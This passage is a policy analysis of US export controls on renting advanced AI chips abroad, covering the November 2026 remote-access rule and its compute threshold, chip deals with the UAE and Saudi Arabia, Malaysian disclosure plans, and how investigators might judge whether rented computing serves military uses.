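The rule also requires a licence for covered chips going to the United Arab Emirates, unless the transaction involves only certain pre-approved entities, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). This provision is easy to overlook because the rule's own summary and most law firms' accounts list only the five other countries. The provision is probably connected to the July 2026 arrangement for eight American companies. A supplier selling to anyone else there may still need a licence, despite the country's new status as a close partner.

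Besides renting or smuggling chips, a Chinese company could design its own and have a foreign factory make them. The rule also closes this route, because BIS has reduced the ways in which factories and packaging companies can show that such a chip isn't a controlled data-centre chip. The change also affects chip designers in other countries. Holland & Knight warns that Israeli designers can't qualify for "authorized" status, so those without separate approval will face immediate disruption.

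### A worked example

Suppose a German company operates data centres in Frankfurt and Amsterdam and connects them so that they share workloads. It rents 500 H100s in Frankfurt and 400 in Amsterdam to an Irish company whose ultimate parent is in Shanghai.

Frankfurt: 500 × 15,832 = 7,916,000 TPP

Amsterdam: 400 × 15,832 = 6,332,800 TPP

Together: 14,248,800 TPP

The H100 is a covered chip. The second and third questions raise no problem, because neither Germany nor the Netherlands is on the list of destinations that need a licence, and the operator is German-owned. The fourth question does raise a problem, because the customer's parent is Chinese and the linked sites together provide about 14.2 million TPP, although each is below the limit on its own.

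If the rental is new, the operator needs a licence before it provides the capacity. If the rental began before the rule, the operator has until 17 February 2027. The rule also affects new shipments, because it applies according to what the data centre provides to restricted companies, not which customer will use the new chips. A supplier that knows about the rental would therefore need a licence to send covered chips to either site, even if the operator wanted them for a German university.

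The operator could get below the limit by taking back 143 chips, which would leave the customer with 757 and about 11.98 million TPP. But it might still need a licence, because BIS says the 2023 rule already requires one when a restricted company is the main remote user of a data centre, with more than 50% of its total computing. If the Frankfurt site has only 900 H100s, a customer with 500 of them uses 56%. On BIS's reading, a licence would then be required at 7.9 million TPP, and may have been required for years.

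Small changes to the facts can change the answer:

| Change to the example | Result under section 744.24 |
|---|---|
| The two sites don't work together | No licence, since each is below 12 million TPP |
| The chips are B200s | Each site exceeds the limit on its own, with 18 million and 14.4 million TPP |
| One Chinese company rents the 500 chips and an unrelated one rents the 400 | Unclear |
| The customer is fully Irish but trains a model for a Chinese company | Licence needed |
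| The customer only recommends videos | Probably exempt if the supplier reports it, though the rule's introduction suggests otherwise |
| Both sites are in Malaysia | Licence needed, and a second requirement applies when chips are delivered |
| Both sites are in Texas | No licence, because the chips have not left the United States |

### How much capacity China rents abroad

BIS did not estimate how much computing the rule would affect, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). The best available figure is still ChinaTalk's estimate that China rents about a fifth of its capacity abroad.

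A rough calculation gives an idea of the scale. Epoch AI's figures for Chinese-owned and smuggled chips add up to about 1.76 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If those are the four-fifths of China's capacity that it doesn't rent, then

rented capacity = 1.76 million ÷ 0.8 × 0.2 = 440,000 H100-equivalents

This is about 580 times the new limit. The result combines rough estimates from two sources with different dates, so the true figure could easily be half or twice as large. It is probably already out of date, since a single large cluster can change it noticeably. The 36,000 B200s planned for ByteDance in Malaysia would add about 1.3 billion TPP, or 82,000 H100-equivalents, which is 108 times the limit.

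Most of the known rented capacity is in a few very large clusters in Johor, so a limit ten times higher would still have covered most of the rentals that worried US officials. The low limit is useful mainly for making it harder for a customer to replace one large cluster with many small ones.

### Can BIS regulate a rental?

BIS's legal authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers exports, re-exports and transfers of goods, software and technology. Renting out computing capacity doesn't obviously fit, because the customer sends data over a network and never receives the chip. BIS itself once gave this advice. WilmerHale quotes its earlier guidance that computing capacity as a service "would not be subject to the EAR", since the provider doesn't ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user. (EAR stands for the Export Administration Regulations.)

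The November rule avoids the difficulty by regulating the hardware. A supplier needs a licence to send chips to a data centre if the supplier knows how they will be used. This part of the rule seems fairly secure, because export law has long restricted goods according to their use. The claim that an operator "transfers" a chip by giving a different customer access to it is weaker, because the chip's owner and location stay the same. The 90-day requirement for existing rentals is the hardest to defend, since the chip's use may not have changed either.

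The dispute over earlier deployments is even sharper. BIS says the words "for an entity" in its 2023 rule always covered chips that a Chinese company bought indirectly or was the main remote user of, as well as chips delivered to it. BIS advises companies that have violated this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's statements about earlier deployments "significant but contestable". National Law Review more bluntly suggests that BIS is presenting a new requirement as an old one.

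Companies have good reason to object. Nvidia considered the ByteDance arrangement lawful under the old rules, and BIS's guidance that computing services fell outside its regulations gave operators little reason to doubt that such rentals were legal. Operators now have to decide whether to report rentals they believed were legal. Reporting might reduce a penalty, but it could also give BIS evidence of a violation that a court might not have found. Katten recommends talking to a lawyer first.

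### The bills in Congress

Congress could settle much of the dispute by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would expand the 2018 law to let the government restrict foreign adversaries' use of cloud services to access technology such as AI chips. BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority. As of 18 November, the bill had some bipartisan support but had not become law. WilmerHale finds it notable that BIS acted without it.

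A company challenging the rule could cite BIS's earlier support for the bill and argue that the agency wouldn't have asked for a power it already had. BIS could reply that it only wanted Congress to confirm its authority, which is a common reason for legislation. Passing the bill would probably protect future enforcement, but it wouldn't show that BIS had read the 2023 rule correctly.

The AI OVERWATCH Act, another House bill, would let Congress review and block licences for sending advanced AI chips to China and other adversaries, much as it can review large arms sales. Its supporters could use it to stop H200 sales that BIS approves under the January policy. The bill deals with direct sales and would do little about rentals. Neither bill would help officials find out where a chip is, which is the purpose of the Chip Security Act.

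### Too broad or too loose?

WilmerHale calls the 12 million TPP limit "notably low" and points out that the Diffusion Rule's exception for low-volume orders would have let companies export more than twice that amount without a licence. The comparison is a little unfair, because the exception's limit covered all of a recipient's imports, whoever used them, while the new limit applies only to what restricted companies use.

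Every foreign data centre that buys covered chips may have to show its supplier how it screens its customers and who owns them, even if no customer has a connection to China. Customers may regard this information as confidential, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing contracts may not entitle operators to collect it. Katten recommends that new contracts ban restricted uses and resale and give the operator the right to audit, suspend or end the service. A large cloud company can probably manage this, but a small one that sells capacity through brokers may find it simpler to refuse anyone with a Chinese connection, including those the rule allows.

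The opposite complaint is that the rule leaves Chinese companies too many options. The most surprising option is to rent chips in the United States itself. National Law Review notes that chips in an American data centre have not been exported, so section 744.24 does not by its terms prevent this. US authorities can investigate a domestic site much more easily than one in Johor, Malaysia, which may explain the difference in treatment. But a model trained in Texas would be no less useful to the Chinese military than one trained in Johor.

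Another oddity is that BIS presumes it will deny a licence to sell a Blackwell chip to a Chinese company, but will decide case by case whether the company can rent thousands of them abroad. Renting gives the United States some advantages, since an operator can cut off a tenant, while a chip sold to China is hard to recover. Case-by-case review could also amount to a near-ban if officials refuse most applications. The rule's effect will depend heavily on these decisions, the first of which should come before the February deadline if BIS keeps to its timetable.

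A customer could also rent just under the limit from several unconnected operators. Training one model across them would be slow and awkward, but running finished models would be easy. Each operator could honestly report that it was below 12 million TPP, and only someone who saw all the contracts would know that the total exceeded the limit. The rule would work better if BIS required operators to report restricted customers at a lower level, perhaps a tenth of the limit, and compared the names across reports.

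In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar, the House committee's Republican chair, welcomed the rule as "an important step" and said that America's most advanced AI chips are "simply not for sale" to its foremost enemy. That was largely true before November, too. It is harder to stop Chinese companies from using chips that someone else has bought, and a US agency can't audit every landlord, operator and broker in Southeast Asia. BIS therefore also threatens the region's governments. It says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status under US export rules.

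## Conditions agreed with host countries

Besides threatening governments that tolerate evasion, the United States can offer chips in return for promises, as it has done with the UAE and Saudi Arabia since May 2025. These promises can bind the host government, the company that runs the data centre, or both. They can also go beyond export rules, for example by allowing American inspectors to enter the site.

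### What a host can promise

The Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes several conditions for the 5-gigawatt Abu Dhabi campus. American companies would operate the data centres, the United States and the UAE would strengthen know-your-customer checks, and only large US cloud companies and approved providers would get the capacity. Other deals and proposals add security standards, regular reports, inspections and matching investment in the United States.

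The table judges each condition by whether an outsider could detect a breach using information that the operator doesn't control.

| Condition | Evidence of a breach | Could an outsider tell? |
|---|---|---|
| An American company runs the site | Contracts, staff, the company's answers to US officials | Usually |
| Only approved customers use the chips | Customer records and network logs inside the company | No |
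| Guards, fences and screened staff | Images show fences, but not who has a pass | Partly |
| Cybersecurity | Often none until a theft comes to light | No |
| Regular reports | A missing report is obvious, a false one is not | Partly |
| Inspections | The host refuses or delays a visit | Yes |
| Matching investment in the United States | Company filings and announcements | Only if the required sum is public |
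| A change of ownership | Company registers | Only if the condition is clearly defined |

Conditions on investment and ownership are fairly easy to check but do little to stop misuse. The limit on customers matters most for export control, but a breach leaves no trace outside the company because the customer logs in over a network. Inspections are especially valuable because inspectors can check the operator's reports on site, and a refusal to admit them is itself a warning. A government that could get only one concession should probably ask for short-notice access to the building and its customer records.

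### The UAE

The US and UAE governments have published very little about what they agreed. The Commerce Department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* consists of four short paragraphs. It refers to "robust US security standards" without naming them, and promises a working group within 30 days.

The first approvals under the deal, in October 2025, covered only American companies operating in the UAE, such as Oracle. They followed a UAE promise to invest an unspecified amount in the United States, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). In November, the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced that G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. If each GB300 counts as one B300, each company's allowance comes to about 1.9 billion TPP, more than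 twice what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed most countries by default.

Commerce made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but it did not publish them and was still discussing them with the companies. Most of the public detail therefore comes from G42, which told Semafor that it separates its computing equipment from the cameras and cooling systems so that a hacker can't use those to reach the servers. G42 said it also screens customers, staff and visitors, bars Chinese nationals from working at the sites, and monitors computing levels for signs that a customer is training a very large model. Outsiders can't confirm any of this, except perhaps parts of the physical security.

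In February 2026, G42 announced a more ambitious plan, a "common operating picture" that would continuously show where its American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. G42 intends to track use down to the token, the small unit of text that a language model processes. Such a system could give US officials customer information they otherwise lack. G42 described the tracking as an intention, but the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes it as already working, on the same page that calls the system a pilot. The National (2026) reported that Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, said G42 was taking part "on a voluntary basis". If so, G42 could switch the system off without breaking any published condition.

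The United States then stopped requiring licences for many of the UAE's chip purchases. The July 2026 rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), covers UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, as well as G42, its affiliate Core42 and the eight American companies mentioned earlier. BIS says it considers a UAE company's compliance record before adding it to the list of covered entities, and it keeps an export control officer in the country. But the published list contains no security, reporting or inspection terms.

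The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives further notice. To keep them, the companies must become US companies by then or apply again. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that the rule doesn't define "US companies". G42 reportedly plans to become mostly owned by American investors. An outsider could check this in company records, but a shareholder list would not show who was using the chips. The approvals also leave the rules on end uses and end users in place, so G42 should still need a licence to rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies.

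It is unclear how many chips have arrived. The UAE's ambassador announced the first delivery on 8 May 2026 but gave no quantity, according to The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026). In August, a Khazna executive said workers had enclosed two 100 MW buildings at the Abu Dhabi campus and that customers would receive capacity by the end of the year (Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026)). The UAE Embassy promises 500 MW in 2026, two and a half times the capacity of those two buildings. In late October, it was still unclear how far the first phase had progressed, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

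### Saudi Arabia

Humain received its first shipment of Nvidia chips in December 2025, according to Zawya's *HUMAIN receives first shipment of latest NVIDIA AI chips*. By September 2026 its cloud service was running on Nvidia B300s, and it was also using AMD chips (TelecomTV, *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle*, 2026). Neither report gives the number of chips delivered.

American companies are due to run or use much of the planned Saudi capacity. Amazon would manage up to 150,000 Nvidia GPUs in Riyadh, and xAI is working with Humain on a site of more than 500 MW. Humain also runs its own cloud, so the Saudi approvals do not always require an American operator. The public knows even less about security at Saudi sites than at those in the UAE, because Humain has no published equivalent of G42's common operating picture.

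Humain's next purchases indicate how much power its chips need. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) describes an October agreement for about 27,000 GPUs. The first 6,000, all B300s, would use 14 MW, or about 2.3 kilowatts each. At that rate, the 35,000 chips approved in November 2025 would need about 82 MW, easily enough for satellites to detect the site. A further 50 MW of newer chips is reserved for an American customer that Humain has not named. US officials may know who it is, but nobody else can check whether Washington would approve the customer.

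### The tiered scheme of March 2026

In March 2026 the Trump administration confirmed that it was considering similar conditions for buyers worldwide. Tom's Hardware's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs* describes three tiers based on order size. The power figures below use Humain's 2.3 kilowatts per chip.

| GB300s or equivalent | Proposed conditions | Approximate power |
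|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | A simplified process, with some exemptions | Up to 2.3 MW |
| 1,000 to 200,000 | Advance approval, an export licence and some openness about operations | 2.3 to 470 MW |
| More than 200,000 | Investment in American AI data centres, possible on-site inspections and perhaps security assurances | Above 470 MW |

The investment condition followed the UAE's example. Tom's Hardware reports that the UAE had to invest a dollar in American infrastructure for every dollar it spent at home. The UAE promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, which is nominally enough to match almost any data centre budget. Since the full terms are secret, an outsider can't tell which investments count, or whether the UAE would have made them anyway.

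The scheme would have misdirected inspections by requiring them only for orders as large as the whole Nusajaya site, since a site that size is the hardest to hide. The alleged three-week diversion in the Super Micro case, at very roughly 7,300 chips, would have fallen well within the middle tier. A smuggler could also have used several shell companies to order fewer than 1,000 chips each. Even one such order could supply more than four times the amount of computing that a data centre now needs a licence to rent to Chinese companies.

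The administration never turned the proposal into a rule. According to Morgan Lewis, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress on 14 July 2026 that the administration no longer planned to replace the Diffusion Rule. The November rule instead sets limits by country and customer, so investment and inspections are still left to individual deals.

### Malaysia and Singapore

Malaysia has no comparable chip deal and is writing its own rules under American pressure. It doesn't require a licence to import AI chips, but since July 2025 companies have needed a permit to send high-performance American ones out of the country. Data centres don't have to tell the government who uses them. Industry sources estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. That figure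 probably includes ordinary cloud computing as well as AI.

On 12 November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that a new law would require data centres to disclose their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import. He also wants to know where each site is and which companies are behind it (The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026)). The GPU disclosure would cover only chips under US export controls. The government expects to present the bill to Parliament in 2027 (The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026)). The law will therefore probably come too late to help with the US deadline of 17 February for existing rentals.

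Power use is worth asking for because the electricity company has its own meter readings. Suppose a site declares 6,000 B300s, which would draw about 14 MW at full load, but its meter never shows more than 5 MW. Most of the chips must be idle, missing or not yet installed, and an inspector should visit. A reading of 14 MW would prove much less, since other servers could be using the electricity. Officials can use power readings to test a number that the operator has declared, but they can't work out the number of chips from power alone, as Tom's Hardware points out in an objection relayed by The Vanguard USA. Serial numbers would make the test much stronger, but Johari did not say whether the law would require them or allow inspections.

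The plan is weaker at identifying data centres' customers. Johari's ministry says it will collect customer information under the new requirements, but in November it still had no details of customers in China. Many operators have signed confidentiality agreements with their clients. Malaysian law may not forbid the rentals anyway. Asked about Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix, Johari said he could not see which law would apply to a company that bought GPUs for its own use in a data centre (*Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026)).

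Nvidia already limits its cloud partners' Chinese business to 49% of the services they offer, but this limit is far looser than the US rule. A partner with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 to Chinese companies, more than six times the number that now requires a licence. An outsider would need the partner's accounts to check compliance with even the 49% limit.

Singapore has gone further by using its police and courts, as in the fraud charges and the Megaspeed inspection described earlier. But on 12 November 2026 the Singapore authorities said they had "received limited information or assistance" from the United States in their investigation of Megaspeed and other companies. Malaysia's prime minister said a day later that his government had received no formal request from either country. A host country willing to enforce the rules may still lack the evidence, especially when the sales records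 are in the United States.

American export rules may change who runs Malaysian data centres even without an agreement with Malaysia. The rules exempt US-headquartered companies, so analysts expect more of the country's data centre growth to come from American cloud companies, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026). US officials can question those companies directly, which they can't easily do with a local operator.

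### Are the deals worth it?

Supporters say that selling chips gives the United States influence. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes the approvals as part of a policy of "compute diplomacy" and a precedent for later deals. The best evidence of such influence is G42, which cut its business ties with Chinese firms in November 2023, under scrutiny from US lawmakers, and says it builds its data centres entirely with Western hardware. But G42 cut those ties while still trying to get chips, so the example shows what a buyer will do before delivery.

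After delivery, the United States can't take the chips back, but it can refuse to sell newer ones. This gives it considerable leverage over Humain, which plans to install 600,000 Nvidia units and has approval for about 6% of them. The July rule gave up much of this leverage in the UAE, because officials no longer review each sale to a listed company. In *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026), a former Commerce official said there would be no more room for debate within the administration. BIS could use the April 2027 expiry to make G42's voluntary tracking compulsory.

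Washington may be reluctant to press the UAE that hard. *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times, attributes the July decision largely to the UAE's military help against Iran. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Journal that this help doesn't show the UAE can keep a data centre secure. Democrats object that Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser who controls G42, was part of a deal to buy 49% of a Trump family cryptocurrency company. The White House denies any conflict of interest.

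David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, argued in 2025 that a security agreement and a "trust but verify" approach would easily prevent diversion, partly because AI hardware is too bulky to smuggle like diamonds in a briefcase (The National (2025)). The Super Micro case suggests that the hardware's size gives little protection against smuggling, and it gives none against remote use. The approach could still work if US officials do the verifying, but the public has no way to know whether they do. It is sensible to keep some details of a site's defences secret, but publishing how often inspectors visit and whether the operator passed would give little help to an attacker.

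The United States can probably ask the Gulf states for stricter terms than it has published, because Huawei's output is still far too small for it to replace Nvidia at a 5-gigawatt campus soon. The argument that China will supply the Gulf if the United States doesn't could still become more persuasive.

The agreements give US officials better information than they have about a site like Nusajaya. But much of that information depends on the host's goodwill, and the plan to split the Abu Dhabi campus into smaller sites may make the UAE harder to watch from outside. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that the smaller sites would be hardened against attack. Some facilities would be underground, which would protect the chips from drones but hide much of the construction from satellites.

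## Judging whether civilian computing serves military or dangerous uses

An operator can keep all its promises to the United States and still not know what its customers are computing. A chip does the same kind of arithmetic whether it is training a shopping assistant, a program that picks out targets for a missile crew, or a model that can help someone make a weapon or break into a power company's network. The differences are in the training data and in how people later use the model.

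Ownership is therefore weak evidence of how computing is used. In the Johor case, a Malaysian company owned the building and a Singaporean one owned the chips, but neither fact helps an investigator decide whether Alibaba or its customers were using the chips to recommend products or to do work for the Chinese army. An American-owned site could also have a military customer.

A general model's purpose can also change after training. A developer may build a chatbot for office workers, and a naval institute may adopt it a year later. An investigator who examined the training run would have found no military use because none existed yet.

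### Ranking the evidence

The strongest evidence is at the top of this table.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Records of the workload | What the chips actually did | Usually only the customer has complete records |
| Military ownership or control of the customer | The armed forces decide how to use the capacity | Front companies can hide it, and armies also run payrolls |
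| Contracts and procurement notices | A military body wanted or bought a particular product | A notice doesn't prove delivery, and secret purchases don't appear |
| Customer identity | A company that sells to the military is renting the chips | Most of its work may be civilian |
| Staff and research links | The customer has military contacts or expertise | Many harmless companies have them too |

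The value of a sign depends on how much more common it is among military users than among civilian ones:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (share of military users with the sign ÷ share of civilian users with it)

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 hypothetical Chinese customers use rented chips for military work. If 80% of the military users and 20% of the civilian users have staff who have worked with a defence university, a customer with such staff has only about a 7.5% chance of being a military user. If 40% of the military users and 1% of the civilian users appear in procurement notices, a customer who appears in one has about a 45% chance of being a military user. If the two signs are independent within each group, a customer with both has about a 77% chance.

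Evidence about a company also has to be connected to particular chips. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported on a White House memo alleging that Alibaba helped the Chinese military with operations against American targets. The newspaper could not verify the allegations, and Alibaba rejected them as nonsense. Even if true, the allegations would not show that the chips in Johor did any of this work.

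### Military demand for commercial chips and clouds

Procurement notices provide some of the best public evidence about China. In January 2024, Reuters reviewed Chinese tender documents and found that military bodies, state research institutes and universities had bought small batches of Nvidia chips that the United States had banned from export to China. A military body in Wuxi had sought three A100s and one H100. Reuters could not identify the winning suppliers or the purpose, because Chinese military tenders often omit these details. Nvidia said it complied with export law and would act if it learned that a customer had illegally resold chips.

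The Wuxi notices are good evidence of military demand, but the quantities were tiny. Four such chips total about 31,000 TPP, roughly 1/390 of what a foreign data centre can now provide to Chinese companies without a licence under section 744.24. The four chips could run a small image-recognition system but not train a frontier model.

Leaks revealed a case involving a US ally. In August 2025, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, partly in the Netherlands. The reporters used internal Microsoft documents and interviews with people from the company and Israeli intelligence. Microsoft had said in May that it had found no evidence that its technology was used to harm people in Gaza. It opened another review after the August report. In September, it said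 it had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting and had cut off some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

The US military openly buys commercial cloud services. In December 2022, the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for a cloud programme worth up to $9 billion, covering both unclassified and secret work. These companies also serve schools, shops and hospitals around the world. If one military contract were enough to classify all of a company's data centres as military, most of the largest American clouds would be classified that way.

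According to Brookings, Iranian state media made a similar accusation against Amazon, saying that Iran's Revolutionary Guards targeted the company's Bahrain site in March 2026 because it supported US military and intelligence operations. The statement is weak evidence of what the site's computers were doing, because it came from the attacker's own side. Amazon's Pentagon contract makes the claim more plausible but doesn't show that any of the work ran in Bahrain.

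### The military and weapons rules

US export law has several controls based on use, which BIS summarises in its introduction to part 744 of the export regulations. Unlike the limit on renting, these controls apply to any amount of computing.

| Section | Use or user | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| 744.2 to 744.4 | Nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons activities | Any item under US export rules |
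| 744.6 | Support by Americans for weapons programmes or military intelligence | People's work as well as goods |
| 744.21 | Military uses and users | All items for Russia and Belarus, listed items for China and several other countries |
| 744.22 | Military intelligence | Any item under US export rules, for ten countries |

For China, the military end-use rule applies if a supplier knows that a listed item is intended "entirely or in part" for a military use, according to BIS's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*. The rule can therefore still apply to a mostly civilian project. But it adds little to the controls on direct sales of the best AI chips, because those already need a licence for China whoever the buyer is.

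The military-intelligence rule covers every item subject to US export rules but far fewer users. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* defines a military-intelligence user as an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of the armed services or national guard. It names the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department as one example of a Chinese organisation that qualifies. BIS refuses licences under this rule by default.

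A use counts as military-intelligence use only if it supports one of these organisations, for example by developing, operating or repairing weapons or other military equipment. A targeting system for a reconnaissance unit would probably qualify, while the same system for an ordinary artillery unit would more naturally fall under the military rule, which covers a shorter list of goods.

The control on Americans' work can apply even when US export rules don't cover the goods involved, as BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) explains. An American engineer who helped a Chinese military-intelligence agency train a model on Huawei chips could therefore need a licence.

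These rules fit poorly when a model is dangerous because of its capabilities. If a company trains a general chatbot that turns out to be good at designing pathogens, perhaps no one intended to make a biological weapon, so a supplier may have no prohibited use to know about. Cyberattacks are even harder to cover, because BIS's introduction to part 744 lists no section specifically about them. A private criminal group could use rented chips to attack hospitals without being a military or intelligence user. The Diffusion Rule's abandoned control on model weights would have addressed capability more directly.

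### The May 2025 guidance on training

BIS advised in January 2009 that renting out computing is not an export, and repeated the advice in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In May 2025, it did not withdraw this advice but explained how the military-intelligence and weapons rules could still apply to AI training in a foreign data centre.

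BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists three activities that may need a licence:

- supplying advanced chips to a cloud provider that will use them to train models for companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country
- putting chips that the provider already has to that use
- working for or otherwise supporting such training as a "U.S. person".

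The BIS statement applies to the items on this list only when there is knowledge that the model will serve a weapons of mass destruction or military-intelligence purpose, so it does not restrict all AI training for Chinese companies. A Malaysian operator training a translation model for a Chinese publisher would not meet that condition, but it probably would if it knew the publisher was passing the model to a military intelligence bureau.

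The military-intelligence part also can't apply equally to every D:5 country, because section 744.22 covers only ten countries, fewer than half the group. For the others, the statement matters mainly because of the weapons rules.

The statement isn't a regulation, but WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) points out that it can give exporters the "knowledge" that triggers a licence requirement. A company that has read the statement will find it harder to claim that it missed an obvious risk.

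Adding a company to the Entity List may be the threat BIS can carry out most easily. Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* highlights BIS's warning that it may list foreign companies for training models that could support military or dangerous uses, even if they have broken no export rule. It is much easier to show that a model could support military use than that it actually does. This standard also gives an honest company little idea of how much checking is enough.

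### What changed in November 2026

The November rule limits the largest rentals without requiring proof of military use. BIS still justifies the rule by citing military and other dangerous uses, including better weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation, but the same limit applies to a Chinese car company and a Chinese missile designer.

| | May 2025 guidance | November 2026 rule, section 744.24 |
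|---|---|---|
| What a supplier must know | The model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction | The site will provide more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies |
| Minimum computing | None | More than 12 million TPP |
| Activity | Training | Training and running models |
| Harmless use | Outside the guidance | Still needs a licence, except for some recommender systems |

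BIS's summary of the November rule lists four changes. None withdraws the May 2025 guidance or the older military and weapons rules, so these probably still apply. A Chinese weapons laboratory that rented 100 H100s would use only about 1.6 million TPP, well under the new limit, but a supplier that knew what the laboratory was doing could still need a licence.

The new section also lets BIS send "is-informed" letters requiring a licence for particular sales, as WilmerHale notes. BIS already has this power under the military and weapons rules, and a company that receives a notice under them must stop even a shipment that is on its way. Such letters let officials act on secret intelligence about a customer without publishing it, but a customer wrongly identified in this way may never learn what the evidence was.

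### What an operator can learn without reading customers' data

A cloud company has better evidence than an outside investigator, even if it never opens a customer's files.

| Record | What it can suggest | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts, invoices and payments | The real customer, or a reseller acting for one | Whether the stated purpose is true |
| Number and type of chips, and rental period | The largest model the customer could train | The model's subject |
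| Load on the chips | Weeks of steady work across many chips suggest training, while demand that follows the working day suggests a service for users | Who will use the model |
| Logins, storage and network traffic | Where users connect from and how much data they keep | What the data contains, especially if users hide their location |
| Support requests | The software in use and sometimes the project | Anything the customer does not mention |

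Microsoft's second review was a practical test of these records. The company said that it had not accessed the Israeli ministry's data and had relied on its own business records, including financial documents and internal messages. From these, it confirmed that the ministry was using storage in the Netherlands and Microsoft's AI services. But the journalists had already told Microsoft where to look, and an operator with thousands of customers usually has no such lead. The review in May had examined whether Microsoft's technology had harmed people, which business records are much less likely to show.

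A landlord that only houses a tenant's servers can see much less, perhaps how much power the servers draw and who visits them. Mondaq says such companies may have assumed that US export controls weren't their concern, and advises them to find out which GPUs they host, who owns and uses them, and for what purpose. Civil penalties can reach about $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and most violations do not require intent.

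The most useful step is probably to ask customers to state their purpose in writing before the rental begins, then compare that statement with these records. A company that claims to recommend videos but keeps 5,000 chips working together on one job for two months should have to explain why. The explanation may be innocent, since recommender systems need training too. Technical checks on the workload could reveal more, but an ordinary customer has little reason to accept them.

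### Country-wide or use-based controls

The table compares the two approaches using the same 1,000 invented customers. In each row, officials refuse every customer who meets the test.

| Test for refusal | Military users stopped, out of 20 | Civilian users stopped, out of 980 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese headquarters | 20 | 980 |
| Staff link to a defence university | 16 | 196 |
| Named in a military procurement notice | 8 | 10 |

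A country-wide control covers every military user in this example, and no one has to prove how any chip was used. It depends on where a company has its headquarters, which is usually in public records. BIS reminded exporters in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the headquarters test also covers Chinese firms' subsidiaries abroad.

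The drawback is that the rule also restricts the 980 civilian customers. Some will buy Huawei chips, and none of them gains anything by avoiding military work, because the rule treats them all alike. The control also has a gap that the invented group doesn't include: an army could use a front company whose recorded owners live in a country outside D:5, and that company might pass a headquarters test. Use-based rules would still apply, provided someone found the company's connection to the army.

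Use-based controls can fail because the purpose of a general model can change after training, when the supplier no longer has any control over it. A company may honestly promise civilian use, pass the supplier's check, and later receive an order from its government to share the model. Supporters of these controls can still fairly say that most of the harm comes from a few users, and that a rule aimed at them is easier to defend to allies and courts.

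US policy already mixes the two approaches. Sales of H200-class chips to China still need licences, but under the January 2026 policy BIS can approve them for non-military uses. The rule in the Federal Register also requires the recipient to screen its remote users so that military and other prohibited parties don't get access. American officials can't easily test that screening inside China. Another condition caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the amount sent to customers in the United States, which limits the damage if the screening fails.

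The country-wide test seems better for very large clusters. These are the clusters that can train general models, whose later uses nobody can reliably predict, and officials can examine each customer of that size because there are few of them. Use-based rules make more sense for small rentals, even though they will miss many violations. Stopping every Chinese firm from using eight chips would burden thousands of businesses, and a military user could probably find eight chips elsewhere.

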